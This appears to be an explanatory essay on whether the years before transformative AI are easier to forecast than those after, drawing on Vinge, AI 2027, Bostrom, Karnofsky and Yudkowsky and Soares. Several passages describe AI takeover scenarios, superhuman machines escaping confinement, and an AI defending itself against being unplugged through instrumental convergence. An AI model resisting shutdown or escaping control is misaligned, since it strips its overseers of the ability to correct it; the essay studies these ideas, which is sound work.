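# Is the approach to transformative AI more predictable than what comes after?

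## What is being compared, and how predictability is measured

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. AI has not had an effect that large so far. Some forecasters think they can predict the approach, the years before transformative AI arrives, but can say little about the aftermath, the years after. Others think the aftermath is easier to foresee, at least in outline, and still others see no difference between the two periods.

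Part of this disagreement is verbal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, found that much of the apparent dispute over AI forecasts comes from people using different definitions and forecasting different things. Plenty of dispute remains when people share the same definitions and information, but it is easier to see once the verbal part is removed.

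### Transformative AI, takeoff and the blurred threshold

The standard definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough version and a detailed one. Roughly, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In the detailed version, any of these would qualify:

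- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition
- AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its wages, at about the cost of hiring people
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is itself the main driver of such a transition

Transformative AI is a broader idea than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. A system that sped up science enormously but was useless at everything else could still be transformative.

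Open Philanthropy later complained that most people who encountered the definition imagined a much smaller change than it describes. To show the scale, it pointed to six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, which changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), some writers use "transformative AI" to mean a change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others mean something more drastic. Forecasters who have electricity in mind are predicting a milder and probably earlier event.

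A takeoff is a period in which AI progress, or the growth it causes, speeds up well beyond its earlier trend. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, the larger workforce builds better AI systems, and those enlarge the workforce again. Advances that would otherwise take years would then take months or less. A takeoff might begin during the approach and continue into the aftermath. It might also never happen, if AI came to match the impact of the Industrial Revolution while progressing at its present rate.

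Karnofsky's two definitions can place the end of the approach in different years. AI that could do most paid work meets the detailed definition as soon as it exists, even if no employer has used it yet, but historians might recognise the transition in the rough definition only decades later. Open Philanthropy similarly pointed out that the Industrial Revolution's eventual impact may have been almost certain by 1810, though most of it was still to come.

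Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, people put it to wide use, and society measurably changes. The gaps between these stages vary widely. American manufacturing as a whole became more productive only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

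AI research automation, the share of AI research and development that AI does instead of people, has no obvious dividing line either. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share AI did on its own, with people supervising only in broad terms, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. The threshold is therefore better thought of as a stretch of years, and anyone comparing forecasts for the periods before and after it has to leave those years out or say which stage counts as arrival.

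### Date, path and outcome

The date is when transformative AI arrives. The path is the order of events before then and during any takeoff, including which abilities come first, which companies lead and how governments respond. The outcome is the state the world ends up in.

The distinction between path and outcome does not exactly match the one between the approach and the aftermath, because both periods have a path. Someone can find the outcome easier to predict than the date without thinking that anyone could describe the aftermath year by year.

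Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives separate probabilities for the date and the outcome, but includes almost nothing about the path. Karnofsky considers AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, and gives it a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If it arrives, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them will soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them could create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying these estimates gives at least a one in three chance that humans lose their central role this century, and at least a one in six chance that they are replaced by something that could create such a civilisation.

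It is hard to tell from these numbers whether Karnofsky knew more about the date or the outcome. He spread the date over eight decades and gave roughly even odds on the outcome, but his claim about the outcome was very bold. Comparing the two forecasts requires a way to score them.

### Scoring a forecast

For yes-or-no questions forecasters mostly use the Brier score. If $f$ is the probability someone gave, and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is

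$$b = (f - o)^2$$

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose forecasters are asked whether a certain company will release a new model before July. If it does, a forecaster who said 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and one who said 50% scores 0.25. If it does not, the 80% forecaster scores 0.64 and the 50% forecaster still scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

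The Brier score is strictly proper, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, so forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 from saying so, and a worse score of 0.20 from saying 100%. In early 2026, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) averaged 0.086 on ForecastBench, a forecasting test for AI models, after an adjustment for difficulty. Someone who gave a 71% chance to every event that happened and 29% to every event that didn't would score about the same.

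Forecasters need to be both calibrated and informative to score well. A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. A calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless, as Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) showed in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. They simulated a quantity, something like the weather, that follows a bell curve whose centre moves each round. Their ideal forecaster knows the centre and gives a curve with a variance of 1. Their "climatological" forecaster ignores current conditions and gives the same wider curve every time, with a variance of 2. Both passed a standard calibration check over 10,000 rounds. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that forecasts should be as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while staying calibrated.

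The same distinction appears in the algebra of the Brier score. For forecasts $F$ and outcomes $Y$, *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives

$$\mathrm{BS} = \mathrm{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid F)\right] + \mathrm{E}\left[\left(F - \mathrm{E}[Y \mid F]\right)^2\right]$$

The squared gap on the right is the calibration error, the difference between the forecast probability and how often the event then happened. The variance term is the uncertainty that remains after hearing the forecast. For events that happen half the time, a forecaster who always says 50% has no calibration error and scores 0.25. A forecaster who can sort those events into a likely half and an unlikely half, and correctly gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, also has no calibration error but scores 0.16.

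Someone who says that anything might happen after transformative AI, and spreads their probabilities accordingly, could be perfectly calibrated without being informative. A period counts as predictable only if forecasters beat a baseline that takes little knowledge, such as the usual frequency of an event or a straight-line continuation of a trend. A raw Brier score isn't enough to show this, because it depends on the questions. A forecaster who always says 5% about events that happen 5% of the time gets 0.0475, which looks excellent because a perfect score is 0. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed past forecasts of ten years or more and found that most could not be compared with a baseline.

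Luck is a bigger problem here than in most forecasting. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025, when the presidential election has even odds. A forecaster who picks a winner and makes every other forecast depend on that pick will have an excellent record half the time and a terrible one the other half. Forecasts of the aftermath probably also depend on a few shared facts, such as whether people keep control of the AI systems, so one lucky guess could make many of them correct.

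### Equal lead time

Lead time is the time between a forecast and the event it predicts. Forecasts made today have a longer lead time for the aftermath of transformative AI than for the approach to it, and forecasts on any subject tend to be less accurate at longer lead times. A poor record of forecasting the aftermath might therefore reflect only the longer lead time.

How fast accuracy falls with lead time depends on the questions. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, an online discussion of Muehlhauser's article, quotes results from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate then as at 125 days. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues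 (2024) scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had not helped even at shorter range.

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that transformative AI arrives in 2035. A forecast made in 2029 about 2033 and a forecast made in 2033 about 2037 both look four years ahead, and only the one about 2037 crosses the threshold. If it does clearly worse against its baseline, then crossing the threshold costs something beyond the passing of time. (A forecast made in 2037 about 2041 would test something else, whether the aftermath is predictable to people already living in it.)

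Deadlines can distort even this comparison. Many questions about AI are about whether something will happen by a certain date, and these get easier as the date approaches because less time remains for it to happen. A commenter in the same online discussion illustrates this with earthquakes. If the chance of a quake is 0.2% a day, the chance of at least one in a year is about 52%. After eleven months without a quake, the chance of one in the remaining month is about 6%, so the forecaster sounds far more certain without having learned anything about earthquakes. One remedy is to keep the question fixed and collect forecasts at several dates, as *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) did with AI forecasters, but if the question has a deadline, the comparison must still account for the shrinking window.

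The other difficulty is speed. Chan and colleagues calculate that at ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. A four-year forecast would then span forty years of progress at today's rate. If accuracy fell sharply under those conditions, the pace alone might explain it, and the period after transformative AI could still be about as predictable per unit of change as the approach to it.

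### Equal detail

Coarse questions are easier to forecast than fine ones. Muehlhauser notes that a forecaster can be right nearly every time by making only easy forecasts, such as that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years, and can look very well calibrated by giving 50% to fair coin flips. A former prediction-market trader in the online discussion concluded more generally that "how predictable is the future?" has no answer until someone picks the questions, since the sun will almost certainly exist in ten years but nobody knows how a coin will land then.

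People debating AI ask different questions about the approach to transformative AI than about what comes after. Forecasts of the approach are often about exact numbers, and benchmark scores are a common example. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, used to compare AI systems. Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, after which the scores can no longer show progress.

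A time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because the real-world meaning of benchmark results was unclear. The evaluation group METR publishes its measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which mainly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

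Forecasts of the aftermath are usually much coarser, like Karnofsky's claim about the main force in world events. A claim that broad is easier to get right than a forecast of next year's time horizon to within an hour, so comparing their accuracy directly is unfair. It may also be too vague to score. Among Muehlhauser's examples, a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is hard to check, unlike a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000.

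A fair comparison uses the same question, in the same form, for both periods. One suitable question, which Muehlhauser quotes from Philip Tetlock's studies of expert judgment, is whether a country's economic growth will accelerate, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. A random guess has a one in three chance of being right in either period.

### The four possible answers

When forecasts are matched for lead time and detail, the comparison could have four results. Only the approach might be predictable, with forecasters beating the baseline up to the threshold and doing no better than it afterwards. Vernor Vinge argued roughly this in a 1993 essay on the technological singularity. Only the aftermath might be predictable, because the path to transformative AI depends on accidents while most paths lead to much the same place. Neither might be predictable, and forecasters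 who seem to do well on the approach might do so only because of easy questions and short lead times. Or both might be predictable, because whatever regularities make the approach predictable continue afterwards.

The answer can differ for the date, the path and the outcome. A person can consistently believe that the date can only be guessed, that the path is even less predictable, and that the outcome is close to certain.

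## The view that the approach can be forecast but the aftermath cannot

The best-known statement of this view is *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, first given as a talk at a NASA symposium. Vinge expected technology to produce minds more intelligent than people by one of several routes, most of which depended on better computers. He thought this would change the world as much as the appearance of human beings did. He called the event the Singularity, a point after which "a new reality rules" and existing models no longer work.

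### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge was fairly confident about the approach because computer hardware had improved for decades along what he called an "amazingly steady curve". From this he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had already been making the same prediction for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

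Vinge also described how the forecast could fail. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers of the time could fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed for further improvement.

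He expected "symptoms" on the way to the Singularity. Machines would take over increasingly high-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to a shrinking elite, until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. Ideas would spread faster, and even the most radical would quickly become commonplace. Some of these predictions are too vague to score, since he didn't say how much faster ideas had to spread, but economists could measure lasting unemployment caused by machines.

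He offered mainly analogies for what came next. Science-fiction writers had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to the unknowable in the near future. He wrote that they felt "an opaque wall across the future". He explained this partly by speed. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tests changes in the real world, while people can simulate the results in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would begin a period as different from human history as people are from other animals.

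Vinge also thought that the trigger for the Singularity would probably be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers responsible. He imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters." He was therefore confident only about the general trend, a date to within 25 years and a few features of the path. A reader who accepted everything in the essay could still have no idea, a month before the Singularity, that it was so close.

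### The dividing line in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in April 2025, treats events after the end of 2026 as harder to predict. In 2021, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a set of predictions that he meant to continue up to AGI and beyond, but he "chickened out" and published only as far as 2026.

The scenario follows a fictional AI company, and its authors pause the story at the end of 2026 to explain why their uncertainty rises from there. They call the forecast up to that point "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because for 2025 and 2026 they relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In 2027 AI begins to speed up AI research enough to push progress above those trends, and the authors consider these dynamics "inherently much less predictable". Over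 that year the company's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. This pace is roughly the authors' median guess, but they think progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

AI 2027 measures AI's contribution to algorithmic progress with a "progress multiplier". The multiplier is 1.5 if a company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The scenario puts the multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026 and about 3 by January 2027. It attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so a multiplier of 1.5 raises the overall pace by about a quarter, while a multiplier of 3 doubles it. A straight-line forecast can be roughly right when the pace rises by a quarter, but it is badly wrong when the pace doubles.

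AI 2027 also gives a simpler reason for being less certain about 2027 than about 2026, which is that 2027 was further away. Distance in time makes any forecast harder, whereas the feedback from AI to AI research could make the aftermath especially hard to predict. But the scenario's dividing line, between 2026 and 2027, comes before transformative AI has had most of its effects. AI systems in the scenario don't start building robots that build more robots until 2028. The line marks the start of a takeoff, which may be part of the approach.

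### When AI drives its own progress

The argument behind the dividing line goes roughly like this:

1. AI has improved along steady trends because its main drivers, which are computing power, money and human researchers, have grown steadily.
2. Those drivers have grown for reasons that depend little on what the latest AI can do.
3. Once AI does much of the research, AI is itself one of the main drivers of AI progress.
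4. Past trends contain little information about how strong this feedback will be, and small differences in its strength lead to very different results.
5. So extending the trends stops working at about the time AI takes over AI research.

A made-up example shows why the fourth premise is plausible. Suppose the first step of progress takes a year, and each step makes the next 40% harder but also improves the AI that does the research. If every step makes research 50% faster, the first two steps take 1.9 years in total and the first twenty take 11 years. If every step makes research only 30% faster, the first two take 2.1 years and the first twenty take 44. Someone with data on two steps could hardly tell the two cases apart.

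Forecasters have made mistakes about this feedback. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, described one in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team's original model assumed that if AI made software research twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast. But improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so a team twice as productive as an earlier one won't necessarily progress twice as fast. Correcting this mistake was one of the main reasons the team's newer model gave a later date for AI that can fully automate coding. The mistake supports the fourth premise, but it is also evidence that the feedback already complicates forecasts of the approach.

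The second premise is the weakest. Money has always been at least partly inside the feedback loop, because better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. AI also joins the research effort gradually. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project (2026) stopped treating the current rate of progress as the rate people would have achieved alone, because AI had begun to speed up progress by too much to ignore. Yet the forecast did not fail at that point, and the group estimated that progress had run at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. If the feedback grows gradually, forecasts should get worse gradually too, beginning well before transformative AI arrives.

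The trends could also break without any feedback from AI. Lifland expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow considerably within a few years unless AI has automated much by then, since neither can keep growing at its present rate. Extrapolating the trends is therefore a good way to forecast the approach only if the approach is short.

### Wider error bars

Even if the argument is sound, it may show only that forecasts of the aftermath need wider error bars. We can check this against the forecasts Lifland gave on the podcast in early 2026. His median date for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the human coders at a leading AI company, was about 2032, with a one in four chance that it would come later than the late 2030s or 2040. His median for the time from there to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at practically every mental task,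 was two years, with a one in five chance of ten years or more.

Measured in years, Lifland is about as uncertain about the length of the takeoff as about the length of the approach. In proportion, he is much less certain about the takeoff, because his slow case is five times as long as his middle case, compared with about twice as long for the approach. We would expect this from the feedback argument. But Lifland can still give odds on the length of a takeoff, and someone could later score them.

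Forecasts of when the approach will happen aren't very stable either. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The group now also bases its forecasts on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, which excludes any government decision to slow it down. The approach looks predictable partly because forecasters set such decisions aside.

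Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's drafts to make them more engaging, has much wider error bars. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that the gap before superintelligence will be under two years, 50% that it will be under ten and 75% that it will be under fifty. Those odds may be well calibrated, but they would be of little help to a government that had to prepare for both a two-year gap and a fifty-year gap.

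Most of this uncertainty is about pace. *AI 2027* gives an example in which the cost of training a model of a given quality has been halving every year, and AI then makes research a hundred times faster. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days until research ran into diminishing returns and physical limits. If those limits were five to ten years away at the human pace of research, AI would reach them in about 18 to 37 days. A forecaster who misjudged the multiplier would get the dates very wrong but could still be right about how cheap training eventually became. The feedback argument is therefore stronger against forecasts of a takeoff's timing than against forecasts of its end point, at least where physical limits determine that end point.

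Some drivers of progress also stay outside the loop after AI takes over the research. In Lifland's newer model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up software research only about fifteenfold if the supply of chips for experiments and the researchers' judgement about what to try stayed the same. Alexander mentions that new technology usually comes from many people tinkering with the previous generation, so progress may also have to wait for each generation to spread. If one of these bottlenecks limits progress, forecasters could again extend a trend, this time in chip production or the spread of technology. Nobody knows yet which bottleneck would matter most, or whether AI would find a way round it.

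### Inventions beyond human reach

Vinge's wall also depends on an argument about intelligence, which would apply even to a slow takeoff. Anyone who could describe a future invention in full would already have invented it. A mind better than any human mind will, by assumption, invent things that people could not, so people can't describe those inventions in advance. If such minds produce most of the inventions that change the world, people can't foresee how the world will change.

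The argument that the aftermath cannot be forecast depends on what Vinge called "strong superhumanity", a mind that is deeper than ours as well as faster. He distinguished this from "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running much faster, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. A merely faster mind would mostly invent things that people could have invented with more time. AI could be transformative without strong superhumanity, since Karnofsky's definition covers AI that could do most paid work at about the cost of hiring people. Vinge thought that without superhuman minds the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". So part of the aftermath, perhaps a long part, could pass before the argument applied.

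When it does apply, it rules out forecasts of methods much more clearly than forecasts of outcomes. A patient who knows nothing about immunology can correctly expect a vaccine to prevent a disease. Vinge himself forecast outcomes. In the 1993 essay, he predicted that superhuman machines would not remain humanity's tools and that attempts to confine them would fail. In his 1998 replies to critics, he recalled having suggested that after the Singularity, any goal might be attainable if people could state it and objectively measure its success. He accepted that one critic, Michael Nielsen, had found good examples of clear goals that would stay out of reach. Both the suggestion and the counterexamples concern what superhuman minds could achieve, and neither requires knowing how they would do it.

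The economist Robin Hanson objected to the stronger claim that people can't even assign probabilities to what a superintelligence would do. A contributor to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for debating future technology, had written that no probability could be defended for any physically possible action. Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, answered that the contributor probably had no idea how to work out a black hole's temperature either, though others might well know. Failing to find a method is weak evidence that none exists. *Incomprehensible Minds*, another post from the debate, suggests a possible method. Forecasters could use what people know about humans, animals and computers to imagine many kinds of minds, then ask which kinds someone would want to build and which would survive competition.

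That method might miss important outcomes, because an unforeseen invention can create possibilities that forecasters haven't thought of and so can't put odds on. This problem affects open-ended questions, such as what people will argue about in 2060, much more than closed ones, such as whether the world economy will be larger by then. Closed questions have a fixed set of answers, though unforeseen inventions make the odds harder to judge.

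Outcomes also depend on the superior mind's goals, which forecasters have more trouble predicting. Lifland said on the podcast that he and his coauthors forced themselves to choose specific goals for the scenario's fictional AI and gave that choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%. The scenario also splits into two endings after a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other the leading American AI remains on humanity's side. Both are easy to imagine, but the forecasters can't say with confidence which would happen. They don't know what goals training will produce or how a few people will vote, and that uncertainty would exist even if the AI were no cleverer than its makers. Nick Bostrom argued in reply to Vinge that someone who knew a superintelligence's values could predict a good deal about what it would do.

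### What Vinge claimed in 1998

Vinge later defended a narrower position than his claim of a wall. In a discussion that Hanson organized (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, 1998), he argued that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

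"Less understandable" is a matter of degree. Vinge explained that he had used "singularity" partly to mean a prediction horizon, a point in the future beyond which forecasting is said to fail, but he described it as where a smooth, simple model breaks down and a more complicated one becomes necessary. He did not mean that anything became infinite. In *Singularity*, his contribution to the open discussion (Vinge, 1998), he added that his two claims left the form of the world afterwards "not at all specified or restricted". On this reading, forecasters need a better model for the world after the Singularity, and finding one may be very hard but isn't impossible by definition.

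Vinge did not completely give up the stronger claim, which his intuition still favoured. But he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in general terms. Over the previous five or ten years, he had also found a tamer picture increasingly plausible. The conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but have extraordinarily good intuition because of the unconscious processing beneath it. People could understand such a mind about as well as they understand a colleague whose hunches are nearly always right. Reason magazine nevertheless later described Vinge's fiction as being about a future "that may be impossible for us even to imagine".

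Hanson was mostly satisfied with the narrower claim and turned to the timing. Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI and a hard-to-imagine world might come within a billion years, whereas Vinge expected the AI within decades and the transformation within a few years of it. Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. He added that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

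The first problem shows that faster brains aren't necessary for faster progress, but they might still be sufficient. The second problem is weaker now than it was in 1998, when computers didn't do research on their own. But Hanson was right that Vinge had only an analogy with evolution to support his claim that change would be fast, and his claim that the aftermath can't be forecast depends on that speed. If superhuman minds took a century to transform the world, people could keep revising their forecasts as it changed.

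Vinge was less sure of the approach in 1998 than he had been in 1993. He ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely future, but second was a future with no Singularity, because people never learned to manage complex software. In his replies he suggested some signs of which future was coming. He would bet on failure if engineers went on building software by deterministic methods, but if they turned to biological methods for their largest systems, the Singularity was probably coming. In that case, animal or other biological terms might be the best way to describe the most powerful systems in ten or fifteen years. AI companies now talk this way. *AI 2027* quotes OpenAI saying that making its models is more like training a dog than ordinary programming. Vinge's forecast about the path was fairly specific, and it did better than one might expect from someone who also thought that the researchers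 themselves might not see the Singularity coming.

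## The view that the outcome is easier to predict than the path

In the 1998 debate about Vinge's Singularity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was unsure about much of the path. He could not tell whether superintelligence or molecular manufacturing would come first, or whether the first superintelligences would be new programs or fast copies of human brains. He was more confident about the kind of world they would produce.

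### Bostrom's track hypothesis

Bostrom noted that people used "singularity" for several different claims: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what followed. He thought the third claim could be false even if the others were true. He called it "a very strong claim" because it means that people cannot know much about the aftermath, not just that they don't know much now. If it were true, he argued, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell which present actions would help.

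That would be bad news, but it doesn't make the claim false. The argument works better against people who say that the aftermath is unknowable and also try to improve it, because they need at least a conditional forecast that doing one thing will make another more likely. Bostrom made this point again in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and added that the more distant future is not always harder to predict. For example, it may be easy to predict where a traveller will end her journey even when it is hard to predict where she will be an hour into it.

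Bostrom's own forecast was that people will be able to influence a superintelligence's values because they will build it, and that its technology will let it rearrange the world to fit those values. Its values will likely be ones that influential people hold around the time it is built. Each set of values has what Bostrom called an attractor, a state of the world that is as good as possible by that standard. His track hypothesis is that history will enter one of a small number of tracks and follow it to the attractor at its end.

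*Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) similarly argues that as people gain knowledge and power, their desires shape more of the world, so forecasters should pay more attention to those desires. Bostrom expected that people would learn to change their desires with drugs or implants, and that what they wanted to want would then matter most. He suggested that the best guides to the long term might be the limits set by physics and the higher-order desires of whoever was most powerful when that technology arrived.

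He illustrated diverging tracks with two imaginary religions. One of the two will emerge, with about equal probability, and it will be so good at winning and keeping followers that it takes over completely. A forecaster can give each religion only a 50% chance before either exists, but can be nearly certain of the outcome once one has emerged. So even if the track hypothesis is right, the aftermath is easy to predict only for people who know which track the world is on, and the track depends on events along the path.

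Bostrom accepted that a forecaster who knew the winning value might still be unable to work out what the world would look like, or imagine living in it. He also assumed that the builders would give the machine the values they intended. A superintelligence could in principle devote itself to making as many park benches as possible, but he found it hard to see why anyone would build one. He thought a machine would end up with unintended values only if its builders made a serious mistake.

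### The chess argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would have goals nobody chose and would kill everyone.

They decline to give a date. A page of the book's online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, divides questions into easy calls and hard calls, and the date is a hard call. They compare their position to that of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first predicted nuclear chain reactions. When Szilard wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years.

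*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* doesn't claim to know how fast a takeoff would be. It points out that a human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet something about that difference was enough for people to reach the moon. Nobody knows whether AI is close to a similar threshold. But the paper maintains that the speed doesn't affect the outcome. Its argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, whether that takes months or decades.

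*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* explains how the outcome could be easy to predict even when the path isn't. Someone playing against Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves, because they would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to do so. But anyone can predict that Stockfish will win. The piece argues that, similarly, the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

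Yudkowsky had discussed this idea in earlier essays. In one example, he is in a city he doesn't know, and a friend is driving him to the airport. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he knows his friend wants him to catch the flight, can drive and knows the way.

Suppose Yudkowsky assigns a probability to every move the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov might make in any position, and his probabilities are well calibrated. A computer then plays chess by picking moves at random with exactly those probabilities. In any given position, Yudkowsky would make the same forecast for the computer's next move as for Kasparov's. Yet he expects to beat the computer and lose to Kasparov, because a move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, he has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed.

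This example shows that a forecast of the outcome doesn't have to be built from forecasts of the steps. Yudkowsky knows something about how the game will end that he couldn't work out from his forecasts of individual moves.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that many paths lead to the same outcome. Their book includes a story about how an AI might wipe out humanity, but they write in *Resources for Part II* that it isn't a prediction, since a long chain of plausible choices soon becomes improbable as a whole. If a story depends on ten guesses and each has an 80% chance of being right, the whole story has about an 11% chance. But an outcome that can happen in several ways is more likely than any one of them. With five independent routes, each 40% likely to work, the chance that at least one works is 92%.

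This argument depends on the routes being independent. If all five require the AI to have goals that conflict with human survival, and there is a 50% chance that it will, then the total probability can't be more than 50%, however many such routes there are. A longer list therefore makes little difference to someone who doubts that the AI would have those goals.

### Whether anyone knows the goals

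Stockfish's victory is easy to predict because everyone knows its goal, the difference in skill is enormous and "who will win?" is a very coarse question. These conditions are all less certain outside chess.

Yudkowsky wrote that he could predict the result of Kasparov's games because he knew Kasparov's goals. Nobody writes down a modern AI system's goals the way the rules of chess define winning, and its developers can't read them off its billions of internal numbers. A Lawfare review of the book explains that it uses "goals" only in the mundane sense in which a chess engine behaves as if it wants to win. That definition addresses the worry that machines can't really want things, but it leaves open what a future machine will try to do. If the goals are unknown, the chess argument supports only the prediction that the AI will get whatever it is after, which could be almost anything.

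The usual argument for this view is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. An AI trying to cure a disease and an AI trying to make park benches can both do more with extra energy, computers and money, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off. Bostrom used an early form of this argument in 1997, when he wrote that whatever a civilisation values, it can have more of it by colonising space. In his reply to Vinge the next year, he predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation spreading at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to humans, who use resources that an AI could use and might interfere with its plans. They conclude that for almost any goal, the AI would do better without us.

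Instrumental convergence predicts what an AI will seek more reliably than how much of it. An AI whose only aim is to finish one proof by Friday gains little by taking over the power grid, and an AI that is weaker than its rivals may do better by trading with them. Bostrom described another exception, in which a system seeks only its own pleasure and can rewire itself. It would turn its pleasure up to the maximum and lose interest in everything else, including the problem its makers set. He assumed that the system expected no interference, though. If it feared that someone might unplug it, it would still have a reason to defend itself, so the example weakens the prediction of endless expansion more than the prediction of self-preservation.

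He also considered the possibility that every superintelligence would discover a sound reason not to colonise space that people haven't thought of. In that case, the forecast would be wrong about all of them.

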